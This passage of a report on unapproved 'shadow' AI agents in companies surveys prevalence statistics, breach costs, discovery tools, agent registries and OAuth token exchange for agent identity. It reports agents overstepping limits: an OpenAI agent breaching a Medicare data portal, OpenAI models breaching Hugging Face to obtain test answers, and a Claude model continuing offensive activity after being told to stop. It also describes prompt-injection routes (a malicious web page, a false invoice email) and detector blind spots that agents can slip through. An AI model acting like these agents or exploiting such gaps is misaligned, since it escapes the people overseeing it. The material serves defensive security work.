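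Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) separates approved tools from unapproved ones. Reco, which sells security for cloud applications and agents, counted 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms. It also found that four in five AI tools ran without IT oversight, while 79% of ordinary cloud applications were authorised. According to SC Media, "AI tools" here includes browser extensions and MCP servers. A grammar-checking extension would therefore count the same as an agent with access to the payment system.

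The rate per 1,000 employees is also misleading when applied to larger companies. If a firm of 50 people uses 21 different unapproved tools, its rate is 420 per 1,000. But a company with 5,000 employees would probably not use 2,100 different tools, because many employees would choose the same ones. Reco's summary of its methods lists the more than 260 agents and applications that its telemetry covers, but omits the number of customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* describes the telemetry as coming from large enterprises, which makes it harder to tell which firms produced the 414 figure.

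Reco separately examined 500 published MCP servers. Half could run shell commands on the computer that hosts them, and 62% could both read local data and reach the internet, a combination that a prompt injection could use to send files out. Rarely used servers count as much as popular ones in these figures, so they show what published servers could do, not how widely they are used.

### What breaches involving shadow AI cost

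The best-known figures on harm come from IBM's annual study of data breaches, which the research firm Ponemon Institute conducts. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that shadow AI incidents rose from 20% to 43% in a year, and that their average cost rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million.

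Cybersecurity Dive describes the study's 43% figure as a share of security incidents, but Kiteworks, which sells data exchange controls, describes it as a share of breached organisations in *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs*. Either way, the study leaves out organisations without a breach, so 43% is not the chance that a company will have a shadow-AI incident. The study also counts any unapproved AI tool as shadow AI, so the term covers both an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot and an agent deleting them.

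The two costs are easy to misread as a comparison between breaches with and without shadow AI. Both are for shadow AI, in successive years. The average for all breaches also rose, by 12% to $4.99 million. If Kiteworks has the right denominator, the remaining 57% of organisations must have averaged

(4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39) / 0.57 ≈ $4.69 million,

which is about $700,000 less than the shadow-AI group. That gap may have other causes. Larger companies, for example, may have both more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches.

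An older figure of $670,000, still in circulation, comes from the 2025 edition, which compared organisations by their level of shadow AI. Canale and Soulis date it correctly, but *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026), a contributed article in The Next Web, gives it without the year, more than a month after IBM published newer results.

Kiteworks reports that 49% of the shadow-AI incidents in IBM's study led to the loss or compromise of data, 42% disrupted operations and 21% led to a regulatory fine. The study covered only organisations that had already suffered a breach, and its figures do not separate agents from chatbots.

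### Cases with names and dates

The Token Security survey implies that about 270 of its respondents' organisations had an incident, but the Alliance's announcement describes none of these incidents. Public cases come largely from AI developers and security researchers.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent was an intruder that belonged to its developer, not shadow IT, so even a perfect list of the agents that Australian officials use would not have included it. The case is relevant because the government went about three months without knowing that an agent had reached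 one of its health data systems.

OpenAI models also breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. Virtualization Review mentions this case alongside one in which a Claude model continued offensive activity after being told to stop. Here too, the developers knew that their agents existed but had misjudged what the agents could reach and what they would decide to do.

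OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves, is closer to shadow IT. It runs shell commands and can reach a company's Slack messages, calendars and shared drives once an employee grants access. Reco says researchers found that a single malicious web page could take over the agent's control interface, even when the agent accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. A breach at a related service then exposed 1.5 million agent tokens. An employer whose staff had connected work accounts would have needed to revoke the affected tokens, which it could do only if it knew who had installed the agent. Reco does not identify any company that lost data as a result.

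The nearest documented case for an ordinary business is the gap in Copilot's audit log that Korman found by accident at Pistachio. The company had approved the assistant, nobody had attacked it, and no known harm resulted.

### From counts to prevalence and harm

Unapproved agents or automations evidently turn up at most of the companies whose security staff answer these surveys. Nobody has measured what share of all agents goes unseen. To measure this, researchers would have to search the machines and accounts of a representative group of companies, using one definition of an agent, and compare what they found with each company's own list. Canale and Soulis propose a field study of shadow agents on real machines as future work.

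The harm unseen agents cause is even harder to measure, because approved agents cause incidents too. The Token Security survey asked the same 418 people about both discoveries and incidents, which could have helped, but its published totals are compatible with almost any relationship between the two. Since 82% reported discovering unknown agents and 65% reported an incident, between 47% and 65% must have reported both. The companies that found no unknown agents would all have had incidents if the overlap was 47%, and none would have if it was 65%.

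## Finding the agents already in use

The security team should start its search for unknown agents with records the company already has, because reading them takes little effort and interrupts nobody. It can then check employees' computers, code, network traffic and spending, and finish by asking staff. The accounts analyst's invoice agent is a good test for each step. The team also has to repeat the search, since some agents create new ones.

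### App permissions in the identity provider

An administrator can export the identity provider's list of applications that employees have granted permissions to, and first review those that can read or change mail and shared files. Microsoft also advises looking for agent identities without an owner and for old credentials that still work.

The invoice agent appears on this list only as "invoice helper", so someone has to ask the analyst what it is. The list omits her copied database key, and an agent that uses only copied keys or local files would not appear on it.

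Roval AI's blog post *Shadow agents* describes an unnamed company whose audit of app permissions found 23 AI applications that IT had not approved. Of these, 17 could read shared drives containing customer data. One had been summarising meeting transcripts and sending the summaries to an outside service for four months. This is a single anonymous anecdote, but any company can run the same audit. Most of the effort goes into working out what each application does.

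### Administration pages of cloud and office suites

Platforms for building agents keep their own lists of what customers have built. The Microsoft 365 admin centre shows the publisher and owner of each agent in the company's account. Microsoft Defender, a security suite, detects all custom agents made in Copilot Studio. Its inventory also has separate filters for agents built with Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

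These lists can be nearly complete for the accounts they cover, because a platform can't run an agent without a record of it. They leave out any agent an employee builds in a personal account or on a platform the company has not connected. The invoice agent is missing because the analyst wrote it herself.

The cost is mostly licences. To list Copilot Studio agents in Defender, a company needs either an Agent 365 licence or licences for both Defender for Cloud Apps and Copilot Studio. Defender's table keeps several snapshots of each agent, so a plain row count will be too high.

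### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

To find agents that run on employees' computers, the team has to examine the computers. Canale and Soulis divide the evidence on a Windows machine into six layers:

- Identity: the program's file name, location and publisher's signature.
- Process: the command that started the program, its settings while running, and any other programs it starts.
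- Network: its connections and the services at the other end.
- Installation: records of installed programs, editor extensions and code packages.
- Configuration: settings folders, lists of MCP servers, and the names of stored keys for model services.
- History: Windows' records of which programs ran, and the dates on an agent's own history folders.

They also sort agents and related software into nine classes. In this table, "strong" means that a layer is a main source of evidence for the class, and "weak" means that it helps only sometimes:

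| Class and example | Identity | Process | Network | Installation | Configuration | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents (Claude Code) | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Desktop agents (Claude Desktop) | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| AI code editors (Cursor) | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Agents inside other code editors (Cline) | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
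| Programs that run models locally (Ollama) | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| AI browsers and browser extensions (Perplexity Comet) | Strong | Weak | None | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Toolkits for building agents (CrewAI) | None | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | None |
| Home-made agents (a Python script) | None | Strong | Strong | None | Weak | None |
| Supporting software (MCP servers) | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | None |

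Browsers have no network evidence because Canale and Soulis leave web traffic to the company's proxy.

Home-made agents are hard to find because Windows attributes almost everything they do to Python. The file name is python.exe, the installation record is for Python, and the history shows that Python ran. Apart from these records, the home-made test agent left only a connection and a command shell, a program that carries out typed commands.

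### Behavioural twins

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour. The same approach to agents would look for any program that keeps an encrypted connection open and runs commands. Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent. They describe a running program *p* by the pair

*x*(*p*) = (β(*p*), ι(*p*)).

Here β is the program's behaviour, such as which kinds of program it starts and how often it connects to the internet. The other part, ι, covers identities, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins when

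β(*a*) = β(*b*) and ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

If *a* and *b* have the same β, a detector *f* that uses only β must give *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script, the detector either falsely flags the script or misses the agent.

Suppose two scripts each contact an outside service every five seconds and run a command each time. One contacts a language model and the other a public index of software packages. They run the same commands, so only the name of the service distinguishes them.

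The proof is trivial, as Canale and Soulis say, and its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs behave almost exactly like agents. Many programs on developers' computers do. The command npm install, for example, downloads packages over an encrypted connection and starts shells to set them up. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, which draws on data from customers' machines, reports that some of what coding agents do is indistinguishable from normal activity, and some is indistinguishable from an attack. CrowdStrike finds that agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people do. Behaviour rules evidently detect agents, but someone still has to decide whether each alert matters.

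The argument doesn't rule out better behavioural detectors, because real agents and ordinary scripts rarely behave identically. For example, a model's answer arrives in a stream of small pieces, and an agent may run its next command as soon as the answer ends. Both patterns count as behaviour under the definition above. Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules based on processes and connections, and left timing and traffic volume to future work.

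### Combining behaviour with identity

A chat program and an agent may connect to the same model provider, so identifying the provider is not enough to tell them apart. Canale and Soulis therefore look for a process that contacts a known model service and also acts on the computer, such as by starting a shell. Their free Windows program, Agent Detector, lists 39 AI tools and has 184 entries for model services and related sites.

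The program first lists the computer's open connections and the process behind each one, then checks the address at the other end to find connections to model services. It reports a probable agent if a process with such a connection has started a shell, directly or through another program. It also searches for installed tools, settings and history, which can reveal an agent that isn't running. It does not read prompts or documents.

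Windows lists each connection by its numerical address, so the difficult part is matching addresses to services. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its model service, which makes connections to that range easy to identify. Many other providers share addresses with unrelated websites. For these, Agent Detector checks the DNS cache, the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up names and their addresses.

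### What the test found

Canale and Soulis tested four detectors on one laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, which contacted real services with invalid keys, so no model ever answered. Most agents kept a connection and a shell open throughout. They also ran nine harmless workloads for comparison. Three were behavioural twins of the agents, five were ordinary developer tasks such as npm install, and one was a script that had inherited a setting containing a model service's address. They ran the whole set five times and counted an agent as found if a detector caught it in most runs.

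One detector recognised AI products by file name. Another flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted connection and a shell. A broader rule applied the same test to every program.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
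| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, so the interpreter rule scored 9/(9 + 4) ≈ 0.69. Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and npm install. They also missed an agent that used a model on the laptop and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy. It found ten agents in all five runs, but the other two in only three runs. The program had also been changed after earlier versions flagged the harmless script with the inherited setting and missed four agents whose providers share addresses, so those five cases were no longer a fair test. Every scan also ran within seconds of an agent starting, when the DNS cache was still fresh.

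Canale and Soulis say that the test is too small to rank the detectors. The 95% confidence intervals for precision overlap, running from 0.39 to 0.91 for the interpreter rule and from 0.74 to 1.00 for Agent Detector. Precision also depends on how many twins the researchers chose to include. Without the three twins, the interpreter rule would have flagged only npm install by mistake, and its precision would have been 0.90 (9/10). The test is more useful for showing which kinds of agent each method misses.

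### When the evidence disappears

For providers that share addresses, Agent Detector can identify a connection only while the provider's name is in the DNS cache. An agent that keeps one connection open doesn't look the name up again, so the cache entry expires while the agent is still working. In three tests, Canale and Soulis left agents connected to four such providers for six minutes, and Agent Detector couldn't identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. Connections to three of the providers stayed identifiable for two to five minutes. Connections to OpenAI stayed identifiable for 55 seconds in one test and ten seconds in another, and in the last test the cache entry had expired before the first scan.

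Agent Detector normally runs once an hour. If an agent keeps the same connection open for that hour and the name stays in the cache for five minutes, a scan at a random moment has a 5/60 chance (about 8%) of identifying the connection.

Agents that connect only now and then are also easy to miss. One test agent called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans run at random intervals. In only four of those 15 did the tool also detect one of the agent's short-lived shells and label the program a probable agent. In the other 11, it reported only a program using a model service, which might have been an ordinary chat program.

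Three other test agents went completely undetected. One reached its model through a relay, an intermediary service that was not in the catalogue. Another ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. The third ran in Windows Subsystem for Linux, a virtual machine whose processes Windows does not list.

The invoice agent would probably go undetected too. It starts no shell, so Agent Detector could identify it only by its connection. A connection to Anthropic would be enough to trigger a warning, but a connection to a provider that shares addresses would produce only a low-confidence finding and no warning. In either case, the scan would have to run during the 40 seconds the agent is active.

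A scan takes about 0.15 seconds, and hourly scans use less than ten seconds of processor time per laptop per day. Staff time is the larger burden. Canale and Soulis found that packaging the detector for company laptops took more work than building it. The catalogue also needs constant updates. While writing their paper, they found that it lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges and was wrong about a folder that two Copilot products had begun to share.

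### Continuous logging

Continuous logging with a tool such as Sysmon solves much of the timing problem. An alert for any process that looks up a model provider's domain name and then starts a shell works on the same principle as Agent Detector but doesn't depend on the DNS cache, and it could catch an agent that runs for five seconds. To catch the invoice agent, the team would need a looser rule, such as one that reports any Python process contacting a model provider, but that rule would also report approved scripts.

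Canale and Soulis did not test continuous logging. It doesn't reveal an agent that someone has installed and configured but not yet run, so even a company that can afford to store the extra data would benefit from periodic scans.

Security companies sell versions of this approach. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* describes a timeline of the shell commands an agent runs and the files it opens. The company also looks for coding agents that employees have signed in to with personal accounts. Computer Weekly's *Why cloud-native applications need deep command-line observability* describes Shadow AI, a product that records the order and context of a program's actions and is supposed to find informal agents that other tools miss. Shadow AI might do better than the simple rules in the test, which a buyer could check by running it against a few behavioural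 twins.

### Products that recognise named agents

Most products recognise agents from a list of known agents. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender and Intune, its device management service, would discover agents on Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw. The documentation later listed 23 entries, including Claude Code, Cursor, ChatGPT Desktop and GitHub Copilot. Some entries are different versions of the same product, such as the Codex desktop app and its editor extension.

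Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one agent. Claude Code therefore counts as one agent when one person runs it in 15 project folders on the same laptop, and as 2,000 agents when 2,000 employees each run it on their own laptop. Companies that adopt this definition avoid the counting problem that made survey answers hard to compare.

Microsoft Defender automatically discovers agents on computers that meet its requirements, which include a Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 licence and Microsoft's antivirus in active mode. Each record lists the agent's user, device and version, the date Defender first detected it, and any MCP servers Defender found. It also shows whether the agent can act without asking its user each time (its auto-approve status). Analysts can trace which sensitive systems the agent might reach through its user's permissions. Defender therefore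 provides good evidence that an agent exists and some evidence of what it can reach. It does not raise alerts about the agents it discovers, although Microsoft offers separate protection while they run. In June 2026, Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, described the range of protected agents as "narrow but important".

Bitdefender's competing product recognises more than 50 agents and 70,000 "skills", packages that give agents extra abilities, according to The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026). The product collects details of the software and its settings, but not prompts or chat histories. DTEX's *How to detect unauthorized AI agents* promotes capturing prompts to learn users' motives. Prompts can show what an agent is for, but collecting them from everyone is much more intrusive than checking which software is installed.

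None of these lists can include a script an analyst wrote last month. Named-agent discovery is still worth turning on where the company already has the licence, because it finds popular products with little effort. But an empty result means only that the discovery tool found none of the agents on its list.

### Code repositories and automation platforms

A search of the company's code can find agents that haven't run yet and agents on servers, which laptop scans don't reach. Useful search terms include the names of agent toolkits and MCP configuration files, and the addresses of model providers. Agent Detector reads MCP settings from a user's personal folders but misses those stored inside a project, which a code search can find. On automation platforms, administrators can list scheduled workflows and check which ones call a model.

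The monitoring records that developers already keep may also serve as a list of their AI systems. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, propose reading the records in LangSmith and Datadog, which developers use to debug and monitor AI software. These records show which program called which model, so they can reveal a prototype that went into production without a security review. Bandara and colleagues consider such records more complete than any list kept by hand, but the records cover only programs that a developer has connected to the monitoring service, and people who write scripts for themselves seldom connect them.

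Searching repositories requires a scanning licence or developers' time, and someone has to sort the results. Old experiments remain in repositories for years, so a match doesn't prove that anyone still runs the code. This search misses the invoice agent too, because it is in no repository.

### Network logs and expenses

A cloud access broker can find only the services in its catalogue. Microsoft's has more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis. For the invoice agent, the proxy's logs would show only traffic to a model provider.

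A newer Microsoft service, Global Secure Access, can link such traffic to a user, device and process, which would distinguish the invoice script from an approved writing assistant that uses the same provider. The service requires its software on every laptop and decryption of internet traffic, so Microsoft's promise of coverage "without deploying anything new" holds only for companies that already have both. For other companies, the cost is considerable. The service also labels every agent missing from Microsoft's identity system as a shadow agent, so an approved agent that nobody registered gets the same label as an unapproved one.

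Expense claims and company card statements are easier to search. They can show subscriptions and usage charges from model providers that never went through the purchasing department, much as claims for office supplies revealed Bank of America's unofficial computers. They don't show free tools or tools that employees pay for themselves, as the analyst does.

### Asking staff

Employees can explain what an agent is for, who depends on it and which copied keys it uses. The analyst can tell the security team that her script has her database key, which no search of the logs would reveal.

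Many people will not volunteer that they use AI at work. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. These figures include chatbots, but people who hide their use of a chatbot may well hide their use of an agent too.

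This is a good reason to ask last. "Do you use any unapproved AI?" invites a denial, while "What does invoice helper do?" is easy to answer. A promise not to punish people who come forward should also help, though none of these studies tested one. Asking takes staff time and uses up some goodwill, and the answers go out of date as soon as somebody builds another agent.

### Scanning silently or telling the user

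Microsoft's guidance for its laptop scans states that "end users are not notified or affected". Agent Detector shows the user a notice when it finds an unapproved agent. The notice lists the tools, links to the company's AI policy, and requires the user to tick a box before closing it.

Canale and Soulis prefer the notice because it gives employees who don't know the policy a chance to follow it. Silent scanning gives the company a list without informing the employee. The legal duty to inform staff about monitoring, which varies by country, is another argument for openness.

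The notice returns after every hourly scan while the agent is present, so someone could see it eight times in a working day and soon stop reading it. A false alarm interrupts a person who did nothing wrong. A record that a user accepted the notice is weak evidence that they did, because any program running under their account, including the agent, can create one.

Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a silent trial on a small group to count false alarms and complete the list of approved tools. This seems right, provided the company tells the group about the trial beforehand. Once notices begin, one for each new agent or policy change would probably be enough.

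### Blocking an agent or learning what it does

Some agents are dangerous enough to block at once, such as one that an attacker may have taken over or one whose tokens may have leaked, as happened with the service related to OpenClaw. Microsoft's block on OpenClaw stops only the common ways of running it and takes between 15 minutes and eight hours to reach managed computers. The company using the agent should therefore not wait for the block before revoking the agent's tokens and changing any keys it may hold.

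In most other cases, it is better to find out what the agent does before blocking it. Canale and Soulis argue that hasty blocking drives people to personal devices and websites, where the company can see even less. They cite a mathematical model in which a ban on unapproved AI left nearly as much risk as the existing controls. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how people respond, but people who adopted an agent because the official system was too slow will still have the same work to do after a ban.

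If the security team shut down the invoice agent, suppliers might go unpaid while the analyst caught up by hand. By talking to her first, the team would learn that the agent doesn't need to change bank details. The team could remove that permission the same day and keep the agent running while deciding what to do about it.

Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems that companies had identified. Some companies phased out or replaced the system, while others kept it, managed by the IT department or the business unit. Either outcome is possible for the invoice agent, but if it stays, it needs an owner and its own account instead of the analyst's.

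## Registering agents and giving each its own identity

If the company decides to keep the accounts analyst's invoice agent, the security team has to record what the agent is and who is responsible for it, and replace the analyst's mail token and copied database key with the agent's own credentials. An investigator needs both, because the log has to show the agent's account rather than only the analyst's name, and the record has to explain what an account called agent-0147 is.

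### What a registry record holds

No standard list of fields exists yet. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from an IT services firm, asks for an agent's purpose, owner, permitted tools and risk tier before the agent goes into production. ABT Labs adds a unique identifier, an accountable executive, the systems and MCP servers that the agent may use, and a status such as active or suspended. A fuller record for the invoice agent might look like this:

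| Field | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | agent-0147, active |
| Owner | The accounts analyst, with the head of accounts as deputy |
| Purpose | Record supplier invoices that arrive by email |
| Identity | Its own account in the finance database, and a token to read the analyst's invoice folder on her behalf |
| Tools | Mail reader, supplier lookup, invoice entry |
| Data | Invoices and supplier bank details, which go to a model provider under a company contract |
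| Permissions | Read the invoice folder and supplier records, create invoices. No changes to supplier records |
| Approval | Head of accounts and security team, 7 December 2026 |
| Version | Script 1.3, the standing instruction of 4 December, and the model's name and version |
| Review date | 7 March 2027, or earlier if the tools, instruction or model change |
| End date | 7 December 2027, when access stops unless the owner renews it |

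An agent's stated purpose has to be narrow enough to show which permissions it needs. An agent that exists to "record supplier invoices" has no reason to change a bank account number, but a purpose as broad as "help with accounts" would justify almost any access.

The version covers the script, the instruction and the model, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. The company controls the script and the instruction, but the model provider may update the model without changing its name, so it is worth asking for a fixed version if one is available.

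The permissions line in the registry is only a copy of the settings in the mail service and the finance database that control what the agent can do. An administrator can change those settings without opening the registry, so the team needs a program that regularly compares the two and reports differences.

A company also has to decide what gets a record. If 2,000 employees use the same assistant, writing 2,000 records by hand would be impractical, but a single record wouldn't show which employees had connected it to which systems. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's identity service that handles agents, uses a "blueprint" to store what all agents of one kind have in common and gives each agent its own identity based on that blueprint. A company can do the same in its own registry by approving the assistant once and automatically adding an entry for each employee's copy.

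### Three ways onto the list

The simplest way to register an agent is self-declaration, where its owner fills in a form. Only the owner can reliably say what the agent is for, and often only the owner knows about copied keys. But people who hide their use of AI won't fill in the form, and others, like the analyst who thinks of her agent as a script, don't realise that it applies to them.

Automatic registration works for software that passes through a company's deployment system, the program that puts developers' work into service. The system can create a record when it starts an agent, copy the version and tools from the agent's configuration, and refuse to start any agent without a named owner. The technical details in these records are accurate, but the stated purpose may be whatever the developer typed to fill in a required field. Automatic registration misses scripts that run on a laptop,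 because they never go through the deployment system. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US standards agency, points out that such local agents make a central list of identities hard to maintain.

Discovery can add these missing agents to the registry, but with few details. For the invoice agent, the search would supply the name "invoice helper", the analyst's name, a permission to read mail and the date she granted it. The same agent might also appear as a Python program on her laptop and as odd activity under her database key, and somebody would have to recognise that the three entries describe one agent. The record also needs a status such as "found, not approved", because colleagues may otherwise take an agent's presence on the list as permission to use it.

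A company needs all three routes. ABT Labs makes the first one work better by denying credentials to any agent without a registry entry, which gives an owner who wants access a reason to declare the agent. Infosys also requires registration before credentials and leaves the decision to a person. But no one requested credentials for the invoice agent, because the analyst copied a key from her spreadsheet. The rule works only if the team also finds and replaces keys that people can copy.

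### What US federal AI inventories left out

A December 2020 executive order required most US government agencies to compile an inventory of their AI uses every year, and Congress later put the requirement into law. These self-declared inventories cover "use cases", each of which may involve several agents or none, but they show how well self-declaration works when it is a legal duty and an auditor checks the results.

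The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Five of the 20 inventories gave complete information for every use, and the other 15 had missing or inaccurate data. Some left out required fields, such as whether a system was in development or in operation, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

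In February 2024 the GAO looked more closely at the Department of Homeland Security, which had listed two uses of AI in cybersecurity. Officials told the auditors that one of them was not AI. Staff had reviewed entries before adding them to the inventory but had not checked whether each system used AI.

To find systems that nobody listed, an auditor has to compare the inventory with another source, such as purchasing records or network logs. The inventory alone is enough for a reader to notice a blank field or for an expert to notice a wrong label.

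Yearly lists also go out of date. In July 2025 the GAO reported that the number of AI uses listed by 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. At least 539 of the 2024 entries, or 49%, were therefore missing from the previous year's lists. Some were probably older systems that agencies had left out in 2023, rather than new ones. Employees can build an agent in an afternoon and abandon it within a month, so a yearly list would miss many agents.

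The inventories don't give agents identities either. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### From a borrowed key to the agent's own account

The invoice agent uses the analyst's credentials, so the database log records both under the same account. NIST describes the practice as common and advises against it for the same reason security teams tell people not to share passwords.

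Companies often move such a script to a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. The log then no longer attributes the script's actions to the analyst, but if five finance scripts share the account, it can't show which one made the change. The account also needs every permission that any of the five scripts needs.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case much like the invoice fraud. A hurried team connects a procurement agent to an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details, which the finance system approved automatically. The investigators have chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but no single source explains what happened.

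When the agent has its own account, its identifier appears in the log, and the registry links that identifier to an owner and a purpose. The team can also cut off the agent without locking out the analyst or breaking four other scripts. But the log entry doesn't show whom the agent was working for. That matters a great deal for an assistant that takes requests from 300 people, but hardly at all for the invoice agent, which always does the same job for the accounts department.

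Anyone who steals an agent's key can sign in as the agent, so a separate account doesn't prove that the right program used it. NIST notes that static keys and ordinary tokens work for whoever presents them, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage. The invoice agent works for 40 seconds, so a token that expires after five minutes would be enough. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key that the program keeps, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

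A stronger check looks at the program itself. In Infosys's description of SPIFFE, a standard for giving software cryptographic identities, the program sends a checking service evidence about its code and the machine it runs on. The service verifies the evidence and issues a short-lived identity document, so nobody has to store a permanent password in the program. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further, proposing to tie an agent's identity to signatures of its current code and model and to check those signatures at every critical operation.

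The company could do this for the invoice script but probably not for the model, which runs on the provider's servers, so it would have to trust the provider about which model answered. None of these checks would catch the false email, because the attacker altered neither the script nor the model.

### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

When it matters whom an agent is working for, the company can issue a token that names both the agent and whoever it is working for. OAuth is the usual standard for letting software use an account without its password. Its extension *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, describes how a program can trade the tokens it has for one of these.

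Suppose the analyst starts the invoice agent herself and it needs to enter an invoice in the finance system. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The analyst signs in, and the agent receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent signs in with its own credentials and receives a token that represents it.
3. The agent sends both to the login service. Hers goes in a field called `subject_token` and its own in a field called `actor_token`. The request also names the finance system and the permission that the agent wants.
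4. The login service checks both tokens and the company's rules on who may act for whom, then issues a new token.
5. The agent presents the new token to the finance system, which checks and logs it.

The central part of the new token would look like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "scope": "invoices:create",
  "sub": "accounts-analyst",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-0147" }
}
```

The `aud` field names the system that should accept the token, and `scope` gives the permission. The subject, `sub`, is the person the request is made for, and the actor, `act`, is the party making it. A real token also carries an issuer, an expiry time and a digital signature, which prevents the agent from changing the names.

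RFC 8693 also allows a token without the `act` field. It calls this impersonation, because the token then identifies only the analyst and nothing in it shows the finance system that an agent is involved. Implementing token exchange may therefore not make agents any more visible in a company's logs. The security team can check this by inspecting an actual token.

Each arrangement lets a log reader prove something different:

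| Credential | Name in the log | What the entry proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's key | Analyst | Somebody or something used her key | Whether it was her, her agent or a thief |
| Shared service account | finance-scripts | A program with the shared password acted | Which program, and for whom |
| Agent's own account | agent-0147 | Something used this agent's credentials | For whom, if the agent serves several people |
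| Token naming both | Analyst, through agent-0147 | The login service allowed this agent to act for her | Whether she wanted this particular action |

The attacker used the last gap. A token naming both parties would have shown that the agent changed the account number while working for the analyst, and that she did not type it herself. It would not have shown that an email prompted the change. A narrow permission would have helped more, because a token only for creating invoices would not have let the agent edit supplier records, provided the finance system enforced the limit.

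There are also practical obstacles. The invoice agent normally runs at 9:10 whether or not the analyst is at her desk, so the login service would need her standing permission to issue new tokens in her absence. That makes sense for the mailbox, which is hers, but the agent's own account is simpler for the database. Many databases also accept only a user name and password. If a program in between translates the token into a database login, the two names disappear from the database's log unless that program records them.

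### When one agent calls another

The analyst's improved version has one agent that reads invoices and another that updates the database. If the invoice agent passes its token to the database agent, the database log records the update under the invoice agent's identity, even though that agent never accessed the database. If the database agent uses only its own account, the log records only that agent, not the invoice agent or the analyst.

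RFC 8693 handles this by placing one actor inside another. The writer exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the relevant fields become:

```json
{
  "sub": "accounts-analyst",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-0148",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-0147" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor, agent-0148, is the writer, which is making the current request. The inner actor is the reader, which called the writer. An investigator who starts from the changed account number can follow the chain back to the reader and look there for the email.

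However, the standard limits how the finance system may use the chain. In deciding whether to allow a request, the system must consider only the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. A finance system that follows the standard therefore can't refuse the change on the grounds that the chain includes an agent that reads outside email, even though a security team worried about prompt injection would want it to. The team can still set an alert for such chains.

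The chain also breaks if one agent skips the exchange or passes on its instruction in an ordinary message. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* warns that identity, accountability and permissions can fragment when agent A delegates to B and B calls C, and recommends an explicit policy for such chains. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to pass the details of what someone authorised along the whole chain, so that permissions shrink with each handover.

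Standards groups haven't settled on one approach. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent proposals for authorising agents that are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now feeding into work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. A third effort, the AI Identity Management System, is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. A company that builds on RFC 8693 today is using a finished standard, but it will probably have to change parts of its system later.

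### The NIST centre's agent identity project

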